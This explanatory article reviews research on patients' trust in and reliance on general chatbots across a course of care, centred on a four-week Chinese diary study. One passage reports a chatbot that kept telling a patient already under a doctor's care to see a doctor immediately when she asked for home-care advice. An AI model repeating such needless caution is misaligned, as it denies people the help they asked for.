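# How patients use general-purpose chatbots during weeks of care, and how their trust and reliance develop

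## What trust and reliance on a health chatbot mean, and how studies track them

A general-purpose chatbot, or chatbot for short, is a conversational program not designed specifically for medicine. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example, and DeepSeek and Doubao are Chinese ones. People who are ill ask these programs about symptoms, medicines and treatment, and many also see a doctor about the same problem.

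A single question and answer is easiest to study, but an illness usually raises many questions over time. In an invented example, a patient with a burning pain under her breastbone asks a chatbot on the first evening whether it could be her heart and whether it can wait until morning. Two days later she asks what kind of doctor to see, and the night before the appointment she asks what to mention. The doctor prescribes a tablet that suppresses stomach acid, and she asks the chatbot what it does and whether she can take it with her usual painkiller. In the third week she has headaches and asks whether the tablets are causing them. In the fourth week the pain has gone, and she asks whether she can stop taking them. By then she has read about forty answers, and her opinion of the chatbot on day 28 may be quite different from her opinion on day 1.

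These weeks, from a first symptom through visits, treatment and recovery to follow-up, make up a *course of care*. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, who had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks, draw on earlier health research to divide it into stages:

- working out what a symptom might mean;
- looking for information;
- deciding whether and where to seek care;
- the visit to a clinician;
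- making sense afterwards of what the clinician said, and planning what to do;
- carrying out the treatment and managing at home;
- watching for a recurrence, and follow-up.

A patient can go through some of these stages more than once. The stages also differ in what she needs to know, how worried she is and how much depends on the answer. Early on, the most important choice is the *disposition*, the decision about what care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Once she is talking to a clinician, she also faces a choice about *disclosure*, which means telling the clinician that she has consulted a chatbot.

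### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

Patients who look up symptoms with a search engine have to open several pages, notice where they disagree and decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot gives them one synthesized answer and invites follow-up questions. In *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a review of research on the subject, Alon and Levkovich (2026) argue that this changes how people judge what they read. With fewer visible sources to compare, people pay more attention to how clear, coherent, specific and confident the answer sounds, though a wrong answer can have all of these qualities.

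Follow-up questions matter just as much over a month. The patient with the chest pain can add that she is 52, that the pain is worse after coffee, and that her father had heart trouble, and get a reply that takes this into account, which a list of web pages can't give her. But a reply tailored to her is also harder to check, because she won't find a page that answers quite the same question.

The contrast between search engines and chatbots is less sharp than it was. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that most search engines now place a machine-written summary above their results, and that chatbots search the web before they reply. With either one, the sources may be a click away if the patient chooses to check them.

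### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust* is a person's belief that she can depend on a source's answers. *Reliance* is acting on an answer, whatever she believes about it. The distinction is older than chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with autopilots, process controllers and the like, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention turns into action only if circumstances allow. (Strictly, then, they put belief one step before trust. For a patient reading answers on a telephone the simpler definition will do.)

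A patient's trust in a chatbot does not always match her reliance on it. At two in the morning, with no clinic open, she may follow advice that she half doubts. She may also be convinced by advice to see a specialist but never get an appointment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore caution against treating a trust score as a measure of how well people use such advice.

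Researchers also have to measure trust and reliance differently. They usually measure trust by asking people about it. For example, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements, including that the information is trustworthy and that the output is accurate. To measure reliance, researchers need evidence of what someone did, such as taking a tablet, skipping a visit or changing an answer.

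Patients can trust a chatbot too much or too little. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a machine's abilities *calibration*. They call trust that exceeds those abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Lee and See also describe trust by its *resolution*, meaning whether large differences in ability produce large differences in trust, and its *specificity*, meaning whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A chatbot might be good at explaining what a medicine is for but poor at judging whether a pain is dangerous. A patient whose trust was specific would believe its explanations of medicines but doubt its judgments about pain.

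For health advice, *calibrated trust* means trust that is higher when answers are right and lower when they are wrong. This requires judging each answer as well as the chatbot overall. Someone who knows that the chatbot is right nine times in ten, and trusts every answer to that degree, has the right overall level of trust but can't tell which answers are wrong.

Studies can also track *verification*, which means checking an answer against another source, such as a clinician, a website or a second chatbot. Verification is an imperfect sign of distrust, because a patient may check out of habit or be too tired to check an answer she distrusts. It is also hard to measure by asking people. Yazan and colleagues note that earlier studies asked participants only whether they had used an outside source, which gave noisy results. Their own participants installed a browser extension that recorded the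 pages they visited, though this method misses offline checks such as a phone call to a pharmacist.

### Two rates, and an invented month

*Over-reliance* means following answers that are wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting answers that are right. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experimental study of AI-assisted decisions, expresses each as a simple fraction. In terms of a patient's answers:

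over-reliance = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Over-reliance is calculated as a share of the wrong answers only, however few there are. Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient with the chest pain receives 40 answers in her month, 36 right and 4 wrong. Her over-reliance is then calculated out of 4, not 40.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
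|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 3 | 40 |

She rejected 2 of the 36 correct answers, so her under-reliance is 6%. She followed 3 of the 4 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 75%. Of the 37 answers she followed, 34 were right (92%), so she would reasonably remember the chatbot as a good source that month. Her own experience gives her little warning that she catches only one error in four. She may never discover some of the errors, if the complaint clears up by itself or the harm appears only after months.

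Her general level of trust would also look fine, since she followed 37 of the chatbot's 40 answers and 36 of the 40 were right. But she can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily make that easier. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output becomes more convincing.

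Both rates have limits. An over-reliance rate of 75% based on four wrong answers would have been 50% if the patient had rejected one more. One patient's month cannot give a reliable over-reliance rate, so researchers who want one must pool data from many people or plant errors on purpose.

These rates also don't distinguish persuasion from agreement. If the patient already believed the wrong thing before she asked, the chatbot didn't mislead her, though it missed a chance to correct her. In many experiments, researchers therefore record a person's own decision, show the advice, and then ask again. Some of the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect divide only by the cases in which person and machine disagreed at the start. Suppose the invented patient at first disagreed with 10 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, and the chatbot talked her out of a correct view once. Her over-reliance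 by such a formula is 1 out of 12, or about 8%, compared with the 75% calculated earlier for the same month. Two studies can therefore both report "over-reliance" but measure different quantities that shouldn't be compared.

The rates also count all errors equally. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, argues that over-reliance is the worse error in that setting, because a worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training and supervisors to guide her, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument only partly applies to patients. A patient at home has no such training, and if she rejects the answer "go to hospital now", under-reliance could be the more dangerous error.

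Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as an answer and whether it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why this is difficult in conversation. A reply may be partly correct. A patient may accept the explanation but ignore the recommendation, which leaves it unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. An early remark can influence everything she asks afterwards. They suggest logging whole conversations, tracking whether people check the replies, and judging advice by its outcome, which may take days or weeks to emerge.

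### Three meanings of "trust over time"

Writers who say that trust in chatbots grows or fades may have any of three things in mind.

In the most literal sense, trust develops when it changes within one person. A patient might trust the chatbot more in week four than in week one, perhaps because it explained her tablets well, or less, perhaps because her doctor contradicted it. *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data*, a methods paper from nursing research, lists what a strong claim about such effects requires. Researchers must measure the same thing in the same people repeatedly, take account of which event came first, and use an analysis that separates changes within a person from differences between people. A common way to separate them is to calculate each person's average over the whole period and how far she is above or below it at each measurement.

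Comparing heavy and light users does not show whether use builds trust. If people who consult a chatbot daily trust it more than people who consult it twice a year, use may have built their trust, but it is just as possible that they used it more because they trusted it from the start. Studies of learned dependency, the habitual use of AI to solve problems, usually make this kind of comparison, between people with high and low questionnaire scores. Differences between people also may not match changes within one person. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, a study from a different field, found that using fewer apps than was usual for oneself was associated with a greater loss of interest in things, but generally using fewer apps than other people was not.

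Average trust among users can also change from year to year, and it can fall without any individual losing trust. If ten users all rate their trust at 8 out of 10, and ten sceptics who rate theirs at 4 join them the next year, the average drops to 6. Companies also keep replacing the models behind the chatbots, so surveys in 2024 and 2026 measure trust in different products.

Each kind of study is suited to some of these questions and blind to others.

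| Kind of study | Change within one person | Heavy versus light users | Change from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary study | Yes, for as long as it runs | Weakly, as samples are small | No |
| Interview | Only as the person remembers it | Weakly | No |
| Single survey | No | Yes | No |
| Survey repeated with new respondents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survey repeated with the same respondents | Yes, from one round to the next | Yes | In part, as newcomers are missing |
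| Conversation records | Only if they link one user's sessions | Only if they link one user's sessions | Yes, for what people ask |
| Experiment in one sitting | Only within the session | Yes, if it asks about past use | No |
| Randomized trial | Only with repeated follow-up | Yes, if it asks about past use | No |
| Lawsuit or case report | Yes, for one person, after the event | No | No |

In a diary study, people write down each day what they did and felt, so they don't have to reconstruct a month from memory. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which tracks people's relationships with chatbots, cites earlier work that sets four weeks as the minimum for detecting patterns other than a steady rise or fall. A diary alone can't give an over-reliance rate, because a clinician has to review the chatbot's answers to determine which were wrong.

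Experiments fill this gap because the researchers choose the answers and know which are false. Some add a think-aloud session, in which researchers observe participants saying what they are thinking as they do a task. Experiments are less realistic because the question is usually not the participant's own, nothing happens to her if she gets it wrong, and the session ends within an hour. A randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or not, can show how the chatbot itself changes their decisions. Conversation records show what people typed but rarely what they did next. Interviews are useful for learning why people acted as they did, but less reliable for establishing when. Court files and case reports reach researchers because something went wrong.

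Research so far tends to use designs that cannot track a person over time. Of the 27 studies in Alon and Levkovich's review, whose search ended in January 2026, 11 were single-occasion surveys, 10 were qualitative, 4 used mixed methods and 2 were experiments. Nineteen looked at whether people intended or were willing to use such tools. Six looked at verification and four at reliance, and only one recorded what people did afterwards, such as taking a medicine or asking a doctor for a test. Raees and Papangelis found a similar pattern in experiments on AI advice in general, where most studies measure reliance in a single encounter and few examine how it develops.

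## A four-week diary study: what patients asked at each stage of care

Cao and colleagues recruited people in China for their four-week diary study through social media and online communities, using a form that asked about health, planned appointments and familiarity with AI. To qualify, applicants had to have an active health problem, expect several in-person medical visits in the coming month, and have some experience using chatbots for health or well-being. Seventy-five people qualified, and the researchers enrolled 42 after screening calls.

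Three days before the diary began, each participant attended an online session where the researchers went through the questionnaire, gave out a list of available chatbots and showed examples of suitable questions. The researchers stressed, in the session and in a written guide, that chatbots supplement medical care and don't replace it. Participants could then use any chatbot they liked.

For four weeks, participants typed or dictated answers to a daily online questionnaire. On days when they used a chatbot, they reported which one and why, what role it played in their care and how it affected their mood, and they attached a link to the conversation or a screenshot. On days when they saw a clinician, they summarized the discussion. If they did both, they also described how the chatbot's advice differed from the clinician's. If they did neither, they wrote "No consultation today". A researcher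 monitored the submissions and contacted anyone who missed more than three days in a row.

The researchers did not correct bad advice from the chatbots or intervene in what participants did with the answers. This kept the diaries close to ordinary life. However, participants had heard from the research team in the introductory session that chatbots only supplement care, which may have made them rely on chatbots more cautiously than they otherwise would have, or at least write as if they did.

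At the end, the researchers interviewed each participant online for 30 to 90 minutes, asking about particular diary entries and how her view of the chatbots had changed. Three researchers drew up initial themes from seven participants' diaries and interviews, and two then applied these to all the diaries and interviews. They relied on participants' accounts and did not analyse the conversations in detail, so the study can't show how often the chatbots' answers were right.

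### Who kept the diaries

Seven of the 42 participants withdrew or lost contact. The researchers excluded another ten because their entries were consistently too brief or had little to do with their health, which left 25. These exclusions probably make chatbots look more useful than they were to the people who enrolled, since someone with little use for a chatbot would have little to write about. For example, 18 of the 25 (72%) said chatbots helped them describe their symptoms or prepare for a visit. If none of the ten excluded people had such help, the share would be 18 of 35, or 51%.

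Twenty-one of the 25 participants were women, and the average age was 25. All but one had a university degree. The exception was a 56-year-old woman having chemotherapy for breast cancer. She was also the only participant over 30, so the study's evidence about older or less educated patients comes only from her diary.

Ordinary hospital patients in China are quite different. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, enrolled 2,069 patients and accompanying carers at two hospitals in the west of the country. Their average age was 48, 55% were women and only a third had been to college. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a hospital in Sichuan province where the average patient was 45 and 44% were farmers. They sent some patients a link to a free chatbot when they booked an appointment, and patients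 used it before only 17% of those visits. Younger patients and those with jobs were more likely to try it. The diarists, who were young and already used chatbots, come from the part of the population that takes to them most readily. (Men were also more likely to try the chatbot in Sichuan. The shortage of men in the diary study may say more about who volunteers to keep a diary than about who uses chatbots.)

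The participants' health problems ranged from migraine, kidney stones and a broken leg to diabetes and thyroid cancer. They also joined at different points in their illnesses. In the first week, one was already recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), while another had an operation under general anaesthetic on Day 8. Because the first week of the diary was not the first stage of everyone's care, Cao and colleagues had to piece together their account of each stage from different people's diaries.

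Participants used eleven tools. Twenty used Doubao, nine used DeepSeek and only two used ChatGPT. Six of the eleven tools, including AQ from the Chinese company Ant Group, were made for health questions rather than general use. Nine people used at least one of these six, and one of the nine used nothing else. Because Cao and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds separately, their findings apply mostly, but not entirely, to general-purpose chatbots. Thirteen people used a single tool all month. Three used eight each, perhaps partly because the researchers had given them a list of tools.

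### Seeing a doctor in China

Some of the diary questions are ones a family doctor would answer in other countries. Patients in China usually choose a hospital department themselves and book a specialist directly. As Chen and colleagues describe the system, no family doctor refers patients or helps them interpret what the specialist said, and patients rarely see the same specialist repeatedly. Visits are also short, averaging about nine minutes at the Sichuan hospital. At the two hospitals Tao and colleagues studied, patients receiving usual care spent 4.4 minutes with the specialist.

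Cao and colleagues attribute the crowding of hospitals partly to primary care that is too weak to divert patients from them. People in China do use primary care heavily, though. Patients made 10.65 billion medical visits in 2025, and primary care's share of them was rising, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026). The head of the commission put that share at 52.6%, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. But many patients with a serious or puzzling complaint lack a doctor who knows them, tells them where to go and follows them from one specialist to the next.

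The diarists needed such a doctor more than most people do. The 25 participants made 108 visits in four weeks, an average of 4.3 each, compared with a national average of about 0.6 (seven to eight visits per person a year). Eight participants made 75 of the visits. Three made none, although they had expected several when they signed up.

Cao and colleagues argue that chatbots stood in for the missing family doctor, and that they may matter most where care is under strain. The study can't test that with 25 patients in one country. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that this kind of use doesn't depend on the Chinese system. Sackitey, Sheth and Vardoulakis (2026), in *Navigating the LLM Health Era*, ran a 14-day diary study with 18 people in the United States and 18 in India. Participants in both countries used chatbots to look up general health information, work out what symptoms meant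 and make sense of information they already had. The two groups differed more in how they phrased their questions than in what they wanted to know. Americans included personal context in 54% of their prompts, and Indians in 29%. Short visits and direct booking may still make particular questions more common, such as which department to go to.

### How often participants consulted, and the effect of payment

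The 25 participants submitted 587 entries that reported a consultation of some kind, between 8 and 28 per person.

| Consulted that day | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 478 | 81% |
| Chatbot and clinician | 80 | 14% |
| Clinician only | 29 | 5% |
| Total | 587 | 100% |

The shares leave out days when participants did not consult a chatbot. If each person wrote at most one entry a day, as the maximum of 28 suggests, the diaries covered 700 days in total, and participants used a chatbot on 558 of them, or 80%. That is a high rate, even for people who are ill. In the American and Indian study, 36 people recorded health-related use 277 times in two weeks, a little more than once every two days each, but some of them were tracking their fitness and may not have been ill.

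Payment may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues paid $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for "No consultation today", plus $10 for completing the study. Asking a chatbot a quick question was by far the easiest way to earn the $1.50. Someone who consulted a chatbot or a clinician every day would have earned $52 in total, compared with $10 for someone who never did.

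The entries allow a rough check on how much the payment mattered. Participants earned $1.50 on any day they saw a clinician, whether or not they also used a chatbot. They used one on 80 of those 109 days (73%), compared with 478 of the other 591 days (81%), when chatbot use did earn them money. If they had been consulting chatbots mainly for the money, the gap would probably have been wider. But the check is weak, because seeing a doctor gives a patient more to ask about, and because a few people with many appointments account for most of the visit days. A daily questionnaire may also remind people to consult a chatbot, whether or not they are paid for it.

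The study may have turned occasional users into regular ones. One participant with kidney stones had used chatbots only a few times before she joined, but was still writing about her conversations in the fourth week. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which covers the use of chatbots for mental health in the United States, avoided this problem by recruiting only people who already used them for that purpose at least once a week, but its four-week diary had just eight participants. The Chinese diaries are a better guide to what patients who use chatbots regularly ask about than to how often patients in general would consult one.

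### Before a visit

Cao and colleagues report use by counting people, and these are the main counts they give.

| Used chatbots for | Participants (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Diet | 24 |
| Lifestyle | 24 |
| Describing symptoms and preparing for visits | 18 |
| Choosing a hospital or department | 14 |
| Exercise | 10 |
| Changes to their living environment | 3 |

A participant who asked about a topic once counts the same as one who asked every day. The average participant used a chatbot on about 22 days. If she had a one-in-seven chance of asking about diet on each of those days, the chance that she asked at least once in the month would be 97%. The near-unanimous figures for diet and lifestyle therefore don't mean that these topics dominated the conversations.

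Chen and colleagues counted messages, and their results look very different from the diary study's. Two-thirds of the messages that patients in Sichuan sent before their appointments described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause, while 5.5% concerned lifestyle and self-care. Those patients had the chatbot only from booking until the visit, typically about a day, when they were thinking mostly about their complaint, whereas the diaries also covered the weeks of recovery.

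Fourteen diarists asked which hospital or department to go to, a decision the Chinese system leaves to the patient. A patient who chooses wrongly can queue all morning for a few minutes with a specialist in the wrong field. Other diarists asked whether to go at all. The participant with an ovarian cyst caused by endometriosis read in a chatbot's answer that normal bodily changes last a day or two, whereas changes that signal disease last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She relied on this rule to judge for herself that her symptoms were normal. If the rule was wrong for her condition, she had no obvious way to find out.

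Once participants had decided to see a doctor, they used chatbots to prepare. A chatbot advised the woman recovering from the ectopic pregnancy to describe how her wound discharge had changed and what she felt when she moved. Chatbots also advised a participant with vaginitis to check her secretions daily with a cotton swab and note their colour and texture, and reminded one with a painful knee to bring her records, test results and allergy history. This advice is useful to a patient who will have only a few minutes to explain herself, though a well-organized clinic might put most of it on a leaflet.

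Cao and colleagues point out that preparation can also mislead the doctor. If a chatbot has misjudged the problem, the patient may stress irrelevant details and leave out important ones. The diaries can't show how often this happened, because they contain only the patient's side of each visit.

### During a visit and between visits

Most of the study's examples of help "during" the clinical encounter describe things participants did shortly before it or between appointments. A participant with dental problems arrived with three questions she had worked out with a chatbot: what her crown would be made of, how she would chew after the procedure and whether the tooth would discolour. Another, with chronic stomach trouble, had learned to tell the doctor what she ate before an attack as well as what the attack felt like.

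Between visits, the participant with thyroid cancer also asked about a larger decision, which operation to have. On Day 18, she wrote that the chatbot had compared the advantages and disadvantages of three operations, and she called this an important reference in making her choice. Her doctors presumably explained the options too, but the chatbot let her go over them again at home as often as she liked. It is unclear from the entry whether the comparison was accurate or whether she would have chosen differently without it.

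Some participants turned to a chatbot when the clinic had no answer. When the woman with vaginitis developed a fever, a doctor ordered blood tests, which did not show the cause. A chatbot then gave her a long list of possibilities, and she tried to rule them out one at a time. She recovered without learning what had caused the fever. A doctor working through such a list can order tests and examine the patient, but she could rely only on her own symptoms.

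### After a visit

Much of the use participants described came after they had seen a doctor. They asked for details the doctor had left out or they had missed, such as the dose of a medicine or the number of drops to use. Two participants asked what the wording of their test reports meant, and another looked up how a laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat, is done.

They also asked how to live with the condition from day to day. The participant with kidney stones said in her interview that doctors gave her a general direction and the chatbot turned it into specific things to do each day. After surgery, she asked it whether she could do housework. On a day when she felt better between rounds of chemotherapy, the woman with breast cancer asked for recommendations and got television programmes and music she enjoyed. All 25 participants described emotional support from chatbots, and a conversation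 about housework or television could provide some of that as well as information.

When a chatbot turns a doctor's brief advice into daily instructions, it has to supply the missing details, and the patient may act on them as though they came from the doctor. A slightly wrong instruction about diet or exercise, followed every day for a month, could do more harm than an obviously wrong answer that the patient ignores.

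Some participants used chatbots to watch for complications and plan their next appointments. The woman recovering from the ectopic pregnancy consulted one every day about her recovery. On Day 10 she wrote that its answers distinguished normal healing from signs that she should see a doctor promptly, and on Days 17 and 18 she went for post-operative check-ups. Four participants asked whether they needed to go back to the doctor at all. The participant with the ovarian cyst usually had an ultrasound scan and one blood test at her check-ups, but after a chatbot suggested testing her sex hormones as well, she came to think this necessary. Cao and colleagues rightly present this as a patient expanding her own medical agenda, but they don't report whether a doctor agreed that she needed the test.

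### One patient's month

P13, a participant in Cao and colleagues' study, shows how these uses fit together. She was 21 and had a perforated eardrum. In the four weeks, she made 13 visits, more than any other participant, and used eight tools. Her case is extreme, but it covers most of the stages of care.

On Day 1 she asked about her ear and read in the reply that an ear infection could affect the cranial nerves, which run directly from the brain, and that drinking too much coffee would make it worse. She complained in her diary that this made her condition sound very serious. She asked both Doubao and DeepSeek about the possible causes and risks, and both recommended an immediate examination with an otoscope. By her Day 3 entry, the warning about her nerves that had first alarmed her had persuaded her to go to hospital at once, which was a sensible decision for a perforated eardrum.

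A chatbot had also given her the typical symptoms of otitis media, an infection of the middle ear, including a discharge of pus and buzzing or muffled sounds, and she began to suspect that she had it. In her exit interview she recalled telling the doctor this. He asked whether she was sure she had heard an obvious popping sound, and when she said yes, he examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. This is the study's clearest example of a chatbot changing a consultation, apparently for the better. Such effects are hard to judge, because reading a list of symptoms may help a patient notice ones she would have missed or make her too sure of ones she only half remembers. In this case the doctor could check by looking in her ear.

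One patient received a prescription on Day 4 without full instructions, so she asked a chatbot about the dose and how to use the medicine. On Day 10 she wanted advice on looking after herself at home, but the chatbot kept telling her to see a doctor right away. She recorded that it had failed to understand what she was asking for. She was already under a doctor's care by then, so this advice, which had been useful in the first week, no longer helped. A cautious chatbot will tend to repeat such advice when it has no information about the care a patient is already getting.

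On Day 12 she wrote that doctors sometimes don't give a direct answer and that the final decision was still hers. A chatbot had suggested how she might get a more definite reply from the doctor. In less than two weeks she had gone from asking what was wrong with her ear to asking how to get more out of her appointments. She had many appointments where she could try the advice, but the published extracts from her diary don't show how it went or whether using chatbots led to more appointments.

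## Trust, checking and disagreement with doctors in the diaries

Most participants in the diary study could ask both a chatbot and a doctor about the same problem. Much of what Cao and colleagues report about trust concerns how these participants compared the two.

### When the chatbot and the doctor agreed or differed

Cao and colleagues describe a pattern in which a patient first asked a chatbot about her symptoms, then saw a doctor, and then asked the chatbot about the doctor's diagnosis or treatment plan. She used this last step to check the doctor, much like a second opinion, but it took only a minute. If the chatbot's answer matched the doctor's, she felt more confident in the doctor's advice and followed it. If the answers differed, she weighed one against the other and sometimes challenged the doctor.

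A doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy to P18, the participant with vaginitis. According to the chatbot she asked, the treatment was useful, but one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the mucosa, the moist lining of the vagina. She decided to have only one round that month and to ask for medicine instead if the doctor recommended a second. She later discussed this plan with her doctor, who confirmed that it was workable.

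This is the study's most complete account of a disagreement, because it includes the chatbot's advice, the patient's decision and the doctor's response. It doesn't show that the chatbot was right, because a doctor who accepts a patient's wish for less treatment may think the shorter course is just as good, or only that it does no harm. P18 also used two tools, DeepSeek and one made for health questions, and it isn't clear from the published extract which one gave the advice.

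P19 had endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb. Her doctor wanted to schedule surgery that same day because otherwise there would be no bed. She wanted to think about it first and discuss it with the chatbot and her family. In her exit interview she said she felt the initiative was in her own hands. Cao and colleagues present this as a case where knowledge from a chatbot helped a patient stand up to an urgent recommendation. But the deadline she recalled came from a shortage of beds, and plenty of people would want to talk to their family before an operation even without a chatbot. The published account doesn't include what the chatbot advised, whether she had the operation or whether waiting harmed her.

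Other differences were milder. When P02 felt dizzy while recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a chatbot gave her a list of possible causes that included anaemia, but she couldn't tell whether she fitted the description. Her doctor said the dizziness came from weakness after the operation and a drop in blood pressure on standing, and told her to sit for three minutes before getting up. This explanation did more to settle which cause applied to her than to contradict the chatbot's list.

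Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 80 entries that covered both a chatbot and a clinician described agreement and how many described conflict, so it is unclear whether P18's challenge was typical or rare.

### Diagnosis for doctors, daily detail for chatbots

Over the month, participants came to trust clinicians to diagnose and set the treatment plan, and to use chatbots to turn that plan into daily routines. Many said the chatbots gave broad and comprehensive answers but lacked information about the individual patient. Some preferred the chatbot to a doctor for small matters and minor illnesses. Participants gave more positive feedback after questions about diet, exercise and rehabilitation, and more negative feedback after specialized questions.

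This is specific trust in Lee and See's sense. The arrangement is sensible, but the study may have encouraged it. The researchers stressed at the start that chatbots only supplement medical care, and they used the questionnaire to ask participants how they saw the relationship between chatbot and doctor. People asked this repeatedly may describe a tidier division than they actually follow.

The division is also hard to maintain in practice, because patients can change their treatment through daily details while believing that they leave it to the doctor. The number of eye drops to use is a dose, even if it sounds like a daily detail. P18 left the choice of therapy to her doctor but let a chatbot's answer determine how long it lasted.

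### How reassurance fed trust

More than half of the diary entries mentioned emotional support from chatbots. On the day of her operation, P17 wrote that friends might comfort her with kind words, but the chatbot also gave her specific advice about preparations, risks and recovery. P20, who had a painful knee, felt she could describe everything in detail without facing a doctor's impatience. P06, who had an ovarian cyst, said her heart skipped a beat when a doctor frowned, and that the chatbot was gentler.

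P08, the near-beginner with kidney stones, changed her view most clearly. In her 25th diary entry, she wrote that she had first thought of the chatbot as a machine reciting rigid rules, but that talking to it now felt "like chatting with an old friend who understands my troubles". It made her feel warm and secure, and she contrasted it with the many doctors who gave advice condescendingly.

P08's entry is good evidence that her feelings about the chatbot had changed, but weaker evidence of when or why. She described her first impression from memory, weeks later, and Cao and colleagues don't quote an early entry to compare it with. She explained the change by the chatbot's kindness and attention, which matter to someone who is ill, but a chatbot can offer both and still give bad advice about kidney stones.

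Trust in a chatbot can grow with use even when people don't think its answers have improved. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful from day to day, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. An empathetic tone may also increase trust. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to be more active, participants trusted an empathetic version more than a plainer one.

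Accuracy can still affect trust. In *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), people with chronic illnesses said that their trust in AI developed through repeated use, and that they considered the accuracy of earlier answers, among other things. But it is difficult for a patient at home to tell which answers were accurate.

### What lowered trust

The diarists complained mostly about how the chatbots behaved in conversation. On Day 3, P20 wrote that the chatbot couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and that its advice often contradicted the previous day's. On Day 2, P23, who had an infection following liver cirrhosis, complained of long analyses that never reached a clear conclusion. P13, who had a perforated eardrum, compared the chatbot to a "player", someone who has several casual lovers and repeats the same lines to each. P05, who had stomach trouble, was already feeling ill on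 Day 23 when a rambling answer made her feel worse.

Some of these reasons for distrust are better than others. Contradictions are a good reason, because if nothing has changed between two conflicting answers, at least one is wrong. Stock phrases are annoying but are a poor guide to whether the medical content is correct. An answer without a clear conclusion may be the right one when the cause is uncertain, and a patient who prefers firm conclusions may trust a worse chatbot. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven chatbots on 32 patient cases that doctors had chosen for their difficulty, and the failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty.

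None of the complaints that Cao and colleagues quote involves a participant catching a specific medical error and then trusting the chatbot less. People don't always lose trust when they notice an error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked chatbot users about their experiences of false output. Of these users, 31% reported a significant loss of trust, 20% a minor loss, and 49% no change.

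The diaries can't show whether participants' trust generally rose or fell over the month. The published diary questions don't ask for trust ratings, and the appendix contains no weekly ratings. Reading the published extracts in date order could give a false impression of a trend. P23 and P20 complained in the first week and P08 wrote about her old friend near the end, but these are different people, and P05 was complaining at about the time P08 felt warm and secure. The researchers also excluded people who wrote too little, and someone who has lost faith in chatbots may well stop writing about them.

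### Checking with a second chatbot

On Day 7, P23 wrote that she was sceptical of relying on one chatbot because she wasn't sure its analysis was professional enough. She used DeepSeek and two tools made for health questions. Cao and colleagues report that some other participants also compared several chatbots before deciding, as did people in *The Labor of Storytelling*. People may not usually be this careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a general study of how people check chatbot answers, found that they most often searched online, looked at the sources the chatbot supplied or read what other internet users had written, but did none of these consistently.

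A second chatbot helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a patient asks two chatbots yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10% of the questions, or 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 10%. The table includes a case in between, where the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's errors.

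| Errors of the two chatbots | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 85% | 10% | 5% | 5.6% |
| All shared | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is about one-eighth as likely to be wrong as an answer from one chatbot. If they share half of their errors, the risk falls only to 5.6%, and if their errors are identical, it doesn't fall at all. A patient who sees two matching answers can't tell which of these cases applies. If the answers differ, she knows that one is wrong but not which one.

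Real medical questions often have more than two possible answers, so two chatbots can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would warn her. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often when both were wrong. The questions covered many subjects besides medicine and the models are now old, but the finding suggests that better chatbots won't necessarily be better checks on each other.

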